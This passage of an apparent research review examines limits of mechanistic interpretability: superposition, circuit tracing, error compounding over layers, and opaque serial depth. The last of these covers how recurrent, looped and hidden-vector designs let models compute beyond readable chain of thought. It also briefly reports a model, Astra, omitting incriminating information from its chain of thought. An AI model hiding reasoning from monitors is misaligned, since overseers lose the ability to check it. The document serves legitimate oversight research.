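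Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an unintended feature of the design. The network stored its inputs along random, slightly overlapping directions and passed them straight through to the output, alongside the neurons' contribution. Because of the overlap, each input leaked a little into the other outputs. The neurons therefore had to fit

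y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M corrects for the leakage. When the researchers set M to zero, the network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with M in place also fell back to the naive loss as soon as they continued its training without it. The advantage grew with the size of M, up to a point.

Bhagat and colleagues did not work out the full mechanism. Weights they constructed from M alone beat the naive solution but did not match the trained network. Their control still undermines the original interpretation, since a network that really computed 100 functions with 50 neurons should have kept its advantage without M.

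In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the pass-through. With squared error, their network still computed half the functions and ignored the others. They then trained it on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. An error of 1 on one function and 0 on another gives a total loss of 1 with either power. An error of 0.8 on both gives 1.28 with squares but 0.82 with fourth powers, so spreading the error lowers the fourth-power loss.

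The new network computed all 100 functions about equally well. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. To test this account, the researchers moved the activations that one input produced onto another input's set of neurons. The strongest output switched to the second input's function in every pair they tried.

Once each input's set of neurons is known, three numbers describe the rest of the network: one weight for neurons in the set, one for neurons outside it, and one scale for the output. A network built this way had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, compared with 28 times for the naive solution. The researchers could not fully explain the remaining gap, which comes from variation in individual weights.

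So training can produce real shared computation, and people can understand it at least when the inputs and outputs are known. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried gave a shared solution, but language models train on yet another loss, so the experiment doesn't predict which solution they reach. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites another study by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, which found signs that large language models correct errors in individual features. Hänni and colleagues' deeper constructions need error correction to stop interference from building up, so these signs are indirect evidence that large models compute in superposition too.

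### A dense circuit with a short description

Shared computation can be far denser than this. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks with 1,000 neurons to compute all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs, three of which were active at a time. Every neuron contributed to every output, even in layers with enough neurons to dedicate one to each AND.

The circuit is still simple. Each neuron's input weights take only two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25, in a seemingly random arrangement. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. Let A be the average output of neurons with the positive weight for both inputs, C the average for those with the negative weight for both, and B₁ and B₂ the averages for the two mixed groups. Ignoring interference from other inputs, and with a small offset,

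AND ≈ 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂)

If both inputs are active, A is 0.25 and the others are 0, which gives 1. In the other three cases, the terms cancel. Removing most connections would probably ruin this network, but the rule explains how all the connections work together.

### What would make shared computation a wall

Dense connections alone therefore don't show a wall. Researchers would need evidence that large trained models rely on shared computation that no sparse set of connections, in any choice of units, can reproduce and no short rule can describe. One sign would be if the share of virtual weights needed to preserve a model's performance stayed high as dictionaries improved, and the number needed grew faster than the number of parameters as models got larger. Turner and colleagues' result is compatible with this, but it comes from one tiny model and one set of units.

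To rule out the wall, researchers would need to find units that let them discard nearly all of a large model's virtual weights with little loss of accuracy. They would also need to be able to use the remaining weights to predict what happens when someone changes a feature, including on inputs that combine features in unusual ways, where the discarded weights are most likely to matter. These units may not be activation features, and some researchers are looking for them by decomposing the weights directly.

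## Do explanations of single layers add up over a deep network?

Even if researchers could explain every layer of a large model well, they would still have to chain those explanations together to account for an answer. If each step of the chain keeps 95% of what matters and the losses are independent, ten steps keep 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and forty steps keep about 13%. To keep 90% over forty steps, each step would have to keep about 99.7%.

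This calculation may be too pessimistic. The residual stream can carry information past many layers unchanged, so the route to an answer may have only a few steps even in a model with forty layers. Networks may also correct small errors along the way, as Hänni and colleagues' deeper constructions do. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a formula that shows how much this matters. If ε_ℓ is the error after layer ℓ, then

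ε_ℓ ≤ K·ε_{ℓ−1} + δ

Here K is the largest factor by which a layer can multiply an error it receives, and δ is the new error that each layer's explanation adds. If K is 0.8, the total error never exceeds 5δ, however deep the network is. After forty layers, the total can reach 40δ if K is 1, and about 440δ if K is 1.1.

The calculation may also be too optimistic, because errors at different layers can be correlated. When K is 1, forty errors in unrelated directions typically add up to about √40, or 6.3, times the size of one error, but they add up to 40 times its size if they all point in the same direction. That could happen if every layer's dictionary lacks the same feature. Correlation sometimes helps, though, because if every step fails on the same 5% of prompts, the whole chain still works on the other 95%.

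### One feature spread over several layers

Explaining layers separately can make a chain of explanations longer than necessary. In cross-layer superposition, one of the five hurdles Olah listed in 2024, several layers together compute one feature, much as a single wider layer would. A dictionary for one layer captures only that layer's part, so per-layer dictionaries will contain several latents for the same feature.

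Networks also repeat features across layers. In several families of models, activations grow roughly exponentially from layer to layer, so an early contribution fades in relative terms unless later layers amplify it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer language model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is "Denmark". They traced the answer using a separate transcoder in place of each layer's multilayer perceptron. One path of length seven consisted entirely of latents for Copenhagen. If an explanation captures 95% of the effect at each step, it captures only about 70% over seven steps, and the path is broken if a transcoder lacks any one of those latents.

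### Building a replacement model

To avoid such chains, Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer but can write to all the later ones too. At layer ℓ, the strengths of the latents are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

where x_ℓ is the residual stream and JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. The prediction for the perceptron's output at layer ℓ adds up contributions from that layer's latents and all earlier ones:

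ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{j≤ℓ} W_dec,j→ℓ a_j

Training minimises the squared error over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. In the Copenhagen example, the cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole chain with latents in layer 1.

The researchers then built a replacement model by replacing every perceptron's output with these predictions and leaving the attention layers unchanged. Their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the researchers kept only those that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

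The 18-layer model has 17 perceptrons, so a match rate of 50% corresponds to keeping 96% at each. The comparison is loose, since matching a token is different from keeping a share of what matters. Errors also compound, because once one layer's prediction is slightly wrong, later latents receive activations unlike those in their training data. Claude 3.5 Haiku was harder to reconstruct. The error was still 21.7% with 30 million latents, about 235 of them active per token.

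### Tracing one answer

Because the replacement model is often wrong, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected copy for each prompt they study. At every layer and token, they add an error node, which is the difference between the real output and the predicted one. They also freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling between layers at the values the original model had on that prompt. These changes guarantee that the copy gives exactly the original output, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right.

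In this copy, the input to each latent t, before its threshold, is a simple sum:

input to t = Σ_s a_s w_{s→t}

The sum runs over earlier latents, the prompt's tokens and the error nodes. Each term becomes an arrow in the prompt's attribution graph. Error nodes have only outgoing arrows, so nobody can trace them further back.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. To prune it, the researchers ignore the signs of the arrows' strengths and rescale the strengths so that those entering each node sum to 1. If A is the resulting table of strengths, A + A² + A³ + … gives the total influence of each node on every other over paths of any length. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the arrows that carry about 98% of the influence in the graph that remains. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 arrows.

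Two scores measure how much of a graph the error nodes take up. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted toward influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. On one example prompt, completeness was similar for cross-layer and per-layer transcoders, at 0.80 and 0.78, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

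Path length probably explains most of this difference. On another prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Raising completeness to the power of the average path length gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the replacement scores. The match is partly luck, since the lengths and scores come from different prompts, but the calculation shows how a similar loss at each step can produce quite different losses overall.

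These graphs freeze attention, so they cannot show why the model attends where it does. Kamath and colleagues' method addresses this gap. Error nodes can also hide important steps. When Haiku refused a malware request written in garbled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in their successful cases, their explanations capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

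One success was with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it could have worked out the state first. The researchers labelled the latents in the graph and grouped those with similar roles by hand.

One path in the graph led from latents for Dallas to latents for Texas, and from there to latents that make the model output "Austin". Another led from the word "capital" to latents that favour naming a capital, and these also promoted "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

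The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it by intervening on Haiku itself. They suppressed one group of latents at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Suppressing Dallas weakened Texas and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals instead. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

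They then traced a similar prompt about Oakland and found latents for California. When they suppressed Texas in the Dallas prompt and activated California in its place, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a model that relied only on the shortcut would have kept answering "Austin". The changes in other latents are weaker evidence, because the procedure holds activations at preset values up to a chosen layer, which forces some effects before that layer to agree with the graph.

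Some traced routes span several words. In a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Suppressing these latents and activating one for "green" changed the probability of the final word only when done at the line break. The researchers found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either Haiku did not plan or the transcoder lacked the latents.

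### Following a change through many layers

The Dallas-to-Austin example involves only a short chain of steps. For a more general test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to an activation in the 18-layer model and in its corrected copy, then compared how the change spread through later layers. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences compounded over the layers that followed.

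With larger dictionaries, the direction of the effects was about as accurate as before, or slightly less so, and the size of the effects was much less accurate. Of the results so far, this looks most like a wall. However, the real model rescales its activations between layers, which limits how much a change can grow, and the copy keeps this rescaling frozen. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this difference caused the errors in size. It explains the errors in direction less well.

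The graphs did better on a less demanding test, in which the researchers removed each latent and measured the effect on later ones. Over 20 prompts, the strength of influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. A graph can therefore identify which latents strongly affect each other, even if it can't predict exactly what a change will do many layers later.

Cross-layer transcoders may also make the model's computation look shorter than it is. Suppose a network works out "Texas" from "Dallas" in layer 5, then uses "Texas" to work out "Austin" in layer 10. A single latent for Dallas in layer 1 could write both outputs, and the sparsity penalty would favour this because it needs only one active latent. The reconstruction would be accurate on ordinary text, but the resulting graph would show Austin coming straight from Dallas. In the Copenhagen example,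 the per-layer graph shows latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer graph leaves this out. A short path in the graph is therefore weak evidence that the network takes few steps.

### Replications and improvements

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues have collected replications and extensions of this work from researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Two papers from 2026 extend it to other kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* traces models that take images as well as text, though human experts still derive the final circuit. *DifFRACT* covers an image generator, where transcoders balanced sparsity and accuracy at least as well as sparse autoencoders in all six comparisons.

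Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, improved the transcoder itself. They first allowed ten active latents in every layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. This left 5–12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. They then pooled the latents of all layers and kept the 360 strongest for each token, so that layers that were harder to explain could use more.

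The average unexplained share fell only slightly, from 27.6% to 27.1%. Completeness, which is measured at single nodes, rose from 0.894 to 0.902. The replacement score, which is measured over whole paths, rose more, from 0.577 to 0.617, because small gains at each node compound along a path.

Doubling the number of latents reduced the unexplained share by only about 11%. If the loss at each step shrank at that rate, reducing it from 5% to the 0.26% needed to keep 90% of the behaviour over forty steps would take about 100 million times as many latents. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, since Zhuo and colleagues varied the number of latents only fourfold, and it treats unexplained variance as if it were lost behaviour. But it suggests that explaining long chains with larger dictionaries alone would take a very large amount of compute.

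Rewording a prompt also tests whether an explanation holds beyond the case it was made for. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a verifier, a program that computes a guaranteed upper limit on the gap between a model and its dictionary over a whole region of activations. For GPT-2, both this limit and the largest gaps they found by searching for bad cases rose in later layers, so the rise in the limit is not just a weakness of the verifier.

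However, these results do not show that errors compound across layers, because Ladner and Althoff checked each layer separately. Verifiers cannot yet handle a whole language model. They also measured the gap in absolute terms, and GPT-2's activations grow with depth, so some of the rise may only reflect larger activations. Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 to keep the gap small reduced the guaranteed limit on the gap by about 90%, which suggests that much of the gap at that layer came from the training method.

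### Turning an explanation into a proof

A good explanation of a network should make it possible to prove that the network works without running it on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head. The transformers were trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and their accuracy averaged 99.92%. The explanation is that the head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention for each increase of 1 in its value, and copies the number it attends to.

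Running a transformer on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding. The shorter proofs use parts of the explanation to avoid checking most of the inputs. Where the explanation leaves something out, they assume the value that would lower accuracy the most. The table shows the accuracy that different proofs guarantee.

| What the proof uses | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
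|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The paths and what the head does | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding uncertain terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

Each proof is valid, but the shorter ones guarantee less because they make more worst-case assumptions. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees tended to be better for transformers that matched the explanation more closely. The guaranteed accuracy can therefore be used to test the explanation as well as the network.

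Small unexplained errors caused the most trouble when they passed through several steps. The head's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. One simple pattern in the product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so a proof that keeps only this pattern makes a small error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified the individual matrices and assumed that their errors combined in the worst way, the upper limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the resulting proof guaranteed nothing useful.

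A simpler example shows why. If each of forty factors could be off by 5%, their product could be too large by a factor of 1.05⁴⁰, or about 7. If the errors are independent, the product is typically off by only about 32%. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it shows that the errors don't all go in the same direction. Multiplying out the matrices would show this, but it makes the proof longer. Gross and colleagues speculate that often no short argument for this exists, in which case even a network whose errors mostly cancel would have no short proof.

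All of this happened within a single layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines how to produce such proofs automatically for deeper networks by using a crosscoder, which is a dictionary with one set of latents for many layers. On a small model that writes children's stories, the method gave a meaningful limit for a single perceptron layer but not for the whole model. Part of the error comes from several latents acting on the same neuron, and training with a penalty on such interactions can remove some of it. In one layer, keeping only the strongest latent at each neuron preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance with the penalty, compared with 10% without it.

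*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) aims for a narrower guarantee. It proves statements about a transformer's attention that hold for every small change to a given input. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case. The estimates by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues in the section on rare behaviours work this way, and they too did less well against sampling in deeper networks.

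### Accuracy against the number of steps

A failed proof doesn't show that an explanation is wrong, so proofs alone cannot settle whether depth limits interpretability. Researchers would need to measure how the faithfulness of an explanation changes with the number of steps it chains together, and repeat this with larger budgets. They could lengthen the Dallas question one step at a time, for example by asking for the river that runs through the capital of the state containing Dallas. At each length, they would change an early step, use the explanation without its error nodes to predict the new answer, and compare the prediction with the model's answer.

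If faithfulness fell equally steeply with each added step at every budget, and this held across different methods, that would confirm a wall. Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation results fit this pattern over the sizes they tried, but they tested only transcoders, on one 18-layer model with its attention patterns frozen.

There would be no wall if faithfulness levelled off after a few steps, as it would in a network that corrects errors. There would also be none if larger budgets reduced the loss at each step enough for explanations to stay faithful over the longest chains that models use. Either result would have to hold when the explanation also covers where the model attends, which Ameisen and colleagues' graphs take from the original model. The loss that researchers can tolerate at each step depends on how many steps a network can run before it outputs anything.

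## How long a calculation can a network run without writing it down?

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can chain together in one forward pass, the run through the layers that produces a token. Each layer passes information up to the next, and attention brings in what the model computed at the same layer for earlier tokens. Nothing moves back down, so a result from layer 40 can reach layer 5 only through the tokens the model outputs. The model feeds each of these tokens into its first layer, so a calculation too long for the layers has to continue through the text.

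Before they answer, reasoning models write a chain of thought, which is text that works through the problem. If this text contains the intermediate results, researchers only have to explain the hidden steps between one token and the next.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. This concerns whether the text is an honest account of the calculation, which is a separate question from how much the model can calculate without writing it down, because a model can leave things out of its text without running longer hidden calculations.

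### Counting the hidden steps

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest calculation a model can run between readable points. It measures this length in elementary operations rather than layers, because what one layer does varies between designs. Each operation combines two numbers or applies a function such as ReLU to one. Operations that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so only the longest chain of dependent operations counts. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add pairs of the results, and so on.

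Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a ReLU, for a depth of 2.
- The second multiplies four inputs by weights, adds them in two rounds and applies a ReLU, for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them in two rounds, for a depth of 3.

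The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The true depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, so it could be lower than 9. Finding that circuit is usually intractable. Without the size limit, a giant lookup table could replace almost any calculation.

For a language model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the prompt and the output tokens as readable. They calculated by hand upper bounds on the length of the unwritten calculation in Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The length of the text has little effect on the bound. For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens adds only 120.

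These are bounds on what is possible, not measurements of what the models do. The smallest model has 26 layers, so the bound allows about 170 operations per layer, but many of these only add up long lists of numbers. A step of reasoning, such as getting from Dallas to Texas, may take hundreds of operations. The bound also depends only on the model's design, so it is the same for a model with random weights, which does no reasoning.

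A low bound may not be reassuring either. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem cannot solve certain planning problems. But that result concerns problems that keep growing, so it does not show that 4,490 operations are too few for any particular plan. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from September 2026, quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving as saying that experts on circuit complexity told him a limit on depth is of little use unless it is very low.

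### Designs that bypass the text

Other designs let information travel further without passing through text. The table compares two of them with a standard transformer, using growth rates derived by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. L is the number of layers, D the number of dimensions, T the number of tokens and R the number of reasoning steps. The last column gives an example with L = 60, D = 8,192, T = 100,000 and R = 10,000. It omits constants, so only the ratios between its values are informative.

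| Design | Depth grows like | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain of thought | L(log T + log D) | 1,800 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | 1.3 million |
| Transformer that reasons in hidden vectors | L·R(log T + log D) | 18 million |

A recurrent network carries a hidden state from each token to the next, so a calculation can continue along the whole text without being readable anywhere. Some recurrent designs have much lower depth than this suggests. Mamba's updates, for example, can be regrouped and computed in parallel, as a running total can, so its depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's.

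Reasoning in hidden vectors removes the text from the chain of thought. COCONUT, a method from Meta, feeds the model's final activation back into the first layer in place of a token. An activation can carry far more information than a token. Gemma 3 1B chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so a token holds at most 18 bits, while one of its activations has 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits. If nobody can read the vectors, a thousand passes of reasoning form one long hidden calculation. With forty steps in each pass, keeping 90% of the behaviour over the whole calculation would require each step to keep about 99.9997%, by the simple calculation in the previous section.

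If a model can also store hidden vectors and read them back in later conversations, its size and the length of its text are not enough to set a limit on its depth.

A looped transformer is a less drastic change. It runs the same block of layers several times before outputting a token, so looping the whole network twice doubles the depth. In a *Fortune* article about safety experts' concerns, Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI had used this method in part of Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The forum post relays the argument that looping 32 layers twice is no harder to monitor than running 64 layers once. According to the post, the greater concern is that developers could later raise the number of loops with little effort, which they cannot do with ordinary layers.

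The number of loops per token can also understate the depth of the calculation. In one variant, early loops at a new token can read what late loops stored at previous tokens. Results can then pass from late loops to early ones without being written as text, so the depth grows with every token even if each token gets only a few loops.

### DiffusionGemma's intermediate states

A model's depth depends heavily on which of its states count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines a Google model for which this choice changes the depth by a factor of 26.

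DiffusionGemma writes a block of text all at once, starting with random tokens and revising the whole block up to 48 times. Each revision passes the current tokens to the next, along with one vector for every position. That vector is an average of the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token at that position. It can therefore represent several possible words at once, including words that don't appear in the visible draft.

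DiffusionGemma's calculated depth is at most 608,016 if these intermediate states are unreadable, which is 28.6 times the figure for the ordinary Gemma 4 model it is based on. If they are readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that figure. The higher number assumes all 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make it about seven to ten times as deep as the ordinary model.

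To find out whether the vectors carry hidden reasoning, Engels and colleagues removed most of their content, keeping only the information about tokens with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then examined those tokens on 800 prompts from real users. Even after the first revision, more than 85% of the tokens matched or resembled a word that ended up within ten positions. The vectors therefore seem to hold mostly guesses about the final text.

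This is good evidence for the lower figure, although Engels and colleagues did not rule out that the remaining tokens matter. They also found a calculation that the final text leaves out. They asked for a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In successful cases, the model often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". A reader could follow this from saved intermediate drafts, but not from the finished answer alone.

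Engels and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for other designs. DiffusionGemma builds its vectors from token vectors, which makes them unusually easy to translate into words, while COCONUT-style vectors don't have to be built from token vectors.

### A definition that works before training

In September 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a more specific rule for what counts as readable, which they later set out in a paper. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, want developers to be able to calculate a model's depth before they train it. They therefore ignore how legible its states turn out to be and look at where those states come from. An output counts as a readable point if it meets three conditions:

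- Pretraining on human-understandable material taught the model to produce it.
- Nobody has since added outputs without such a meaning, such as invented tokens or continuous vectors.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data, for instance as a code for its own activations.

Under this rule, DiffusionGemma has high depth regardless of what Engels and colleagues found in its vectors. Sheffield and colleagues think studying such vectors is worthwhile but expect it to become less effective as models grow. An ordinary chain of thought, by contrast, still counts as readable even if later training turns it into gibberish. They accept this because garbled text is hard to define, and because they expect it to be easier to fix in models with low depth.

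The definition that a company can apply in advance is more useful for deciding what to build. Tests like those on DiffusionGemma are more informative about whether interpretability hits a wall, because they measure whether researchers can read the states.

Sheffield and colleagues also simplify the counting. One operation can be any function of two 32-bit numbers, which allows several of the earlier operations to merge. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the earlier figure for the same model. Absolute depths therefore mean little, and they recommend reporting the depth of a secret design as a multiple of a known model's. For a standard transformer, their approximate formula is

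depth ≈ L(4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. With 60 layers, 8,192 dimensions and a million tokens, this gives 5,340. Doubling the dimensions adds only 240, while doubling the layers doubles the depth.

Developers have added layers slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with an ordinary chain of thought whose depth exceeded 17,000, and depth rose roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If computing budgets keep growing at their historical rate, this trend implies that depth will double every three to four years. A switch to reasoning in hidden vectors could raise depth by far more in a single generation of models.

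The measure has known flaws. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a depth of about 12,200 from a repeated rescaling of just 16 numbers. The rescaling uses no learned weights, so it can hardly hide any reasoning. The measure also gives too little weight to the number of models. A large group of models that exchange hidden vectors could do far more computation that people can't read than one such model, even at a similar depth.

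### What a transformer can do without its chain of thought

Depth limits are useful only if some tasks need more depth than a forward pass provides. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy a circuit can reach if its depth stays fixed as the input gets longer. A forward pass is such a circuit, and so is any fixed number of passes in a row.

This leads to a limit that holds however the model was trained. Suppose someone replaces a model's finished chain of thought with filler and then asks for the answer. The filler does not depend on what the model wrote, so only the final pass can contribute to the answer, and accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. He and colleagues also prove that no calculation of fixed depth can closely imitate the chain of thought of a model that beats the ceiling. The hidden calculation that such a chain replaces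 must therefore get longer as the input grows. These results hold even if people cannot understand the chain of thought.

To test the theory, they used a task with a known ceiling. The network reads a list of rotations, each drawn from a set of 60, and has to name the single rotation that has the same effect as all of them in order. The set has the structure of a mathematical group called A₅, in which order matters, so counting how often each rotation occurs is not enough. For long lists, a circuit of fixed depth should do no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. (This depends on a difference between two classes of circuit that complexity theorists have long assumed.)

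Small transformers that wrote down the running result after every rotation solved lists of up to 128 rotations perfectly. When the researchers erased that text, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, against 1.7% for guessing. Other networks had to answer without writing anything, although during training they saw the correct running result at every position. The number of rotations they could track depended on their layers:

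| Layers | Rotations tracked in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

A network can track more rotations than it has layers because it can combine the rotations in pairs and then combine the results, which takes only seven rounds for 110 rotations. Each time the number of layers doubled, the networks could run a calculation nearly four times as long. These networks are tiny and trained for a single task, but the pattern suggests that doubling a model's depth could more than double the number of steps it can run without writing them down, at least when the steps can be grouped like this.

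The results for full-sized models are harder to interpret. He and colleagues described the same task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. With its full chain of thought, the largest got 62% right for four rotations and 29% for eight. Without a chain of thought, no model exceeded 3% at any length. But the models did equally badly on a version where order doesn't matter, for which the ceiling is 100%. Depth cannot explain that failure, and it probably doesn't explain the failure on four rotations either. The models had probably never learned to do such calculations without writing them down.

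On mathematics benchmarks, replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. With filler, the models still solved 13–33% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and the largest model solved the most. Nobody knows how well a model could do on these benchmarks without writing out its reasoning, so the drop shows that these models relied on their text but not that they had to.

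### How much of their depth models use

Large models may use much less depth than their designs allow. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured how much skipping each layer of Llama 3.1 70B changed the later layers on school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the first half had large effects. Skipping one in the second half still affected the prediction of the current token but barely changed the model's computations at later tokens. The second half therefore seems mostly to adjust the probabilities of the next token, without producing intermediate results that the model reuses.

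Csordás and colleagues next tested whether models use more layers on harder problems. If a model answers a question with four linked facts by looking them up one after another, the last lookups should happen in later layers than they would for a question with two. But the average position of the layers that mattered, weighted by their importance, did not rise with the number of linked facts or the difficulty of mathematics problems. They also used linear maps to predict a larger Qwen model's activations from those of a smaller one, and found that the best predictions came from layers at the same relative position. This suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers.

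The study used only ten problems for most of the layer experiments and 20 for each level of difficulty. An average position could also miss a few important layers, or a calculation that combines many steps in parallel. The results are consistent with the traced route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, which needs only two steps, but they are evidence against the idea that these models routinely run long chains of reasoning within a single pass.

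How a network is trained may matter more than its architecture. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of the calculation used deeper layers. This mostly did not happen when they fine-tuned an existing Llama model.

Newer models also seem to do more reasoning without writing it down. Engels and colleagues cite results from 2025 and 2026 in which frontier models increasingly answered questions that required linking several facts, all in a single pass, completed longer tasks without a chain of thought, and did better at mathematics when given meaningless filler tokens. The filler result does not show longer hidden chains of reasoning because, as He and colleagues explain, filler lets a model do more work in parallel but not more steps in sequence. The other two results could come from longer hidden chains or from more memorised shortcuts.

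### Looking for long hidden calculations

To confirm a wall, researchers would have to find a deployed model that runs long calculations without readable intermediate results, and show that these calculations control behaviour that matters. Tasks like the one with rotations are a good test because the model cannot take a shortcut by counting. If the model succeeded on long lists without writing any text, that would show it was doing the calculation internally. The intermediate results would also have to be unrecoverable from the activations, even with methods like those that worked on DiffusionGemma.

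Researchers could rule out this wall for standard transformers by showing that the longest hidden calculations these models actually run are short enough to explain accurately. Depth bounds alone cannot show this, because even a small model's bound allows thousands of operations. For models that reason in hidden vectors, researchers would need to show that they can replace the vectors with readable content without reducing performance, and that this still works after heavy training on hard problems.

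Redwood Research has proposed that companies share the depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and measure what the models can do without a chain of thought. Those measurements need care because a model that fails may still be able to do the task, as the Qwen3 results suggest. Extra training to bring out its best performance could also teach it a hidden calculation that it would never otherwise run.

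## Would other methods, other models or AI researchers get past these obstacles?

Most of the evidence so far comes from using sparse dictionaries to study ordinary networks, in which nearly every weight is nonzero. Some obstacles might disappear under other conditions. Researchers have tried decomposing the weights instead of the activations, training networks that are easier to interpret, and having AI systems do the interpretation.

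### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input, so it tries to split the weights into a sum of parts, only a few of which matter for each input.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed an early version. It treats all of a network's weights as one long list θ and looks for components of the same length with

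θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

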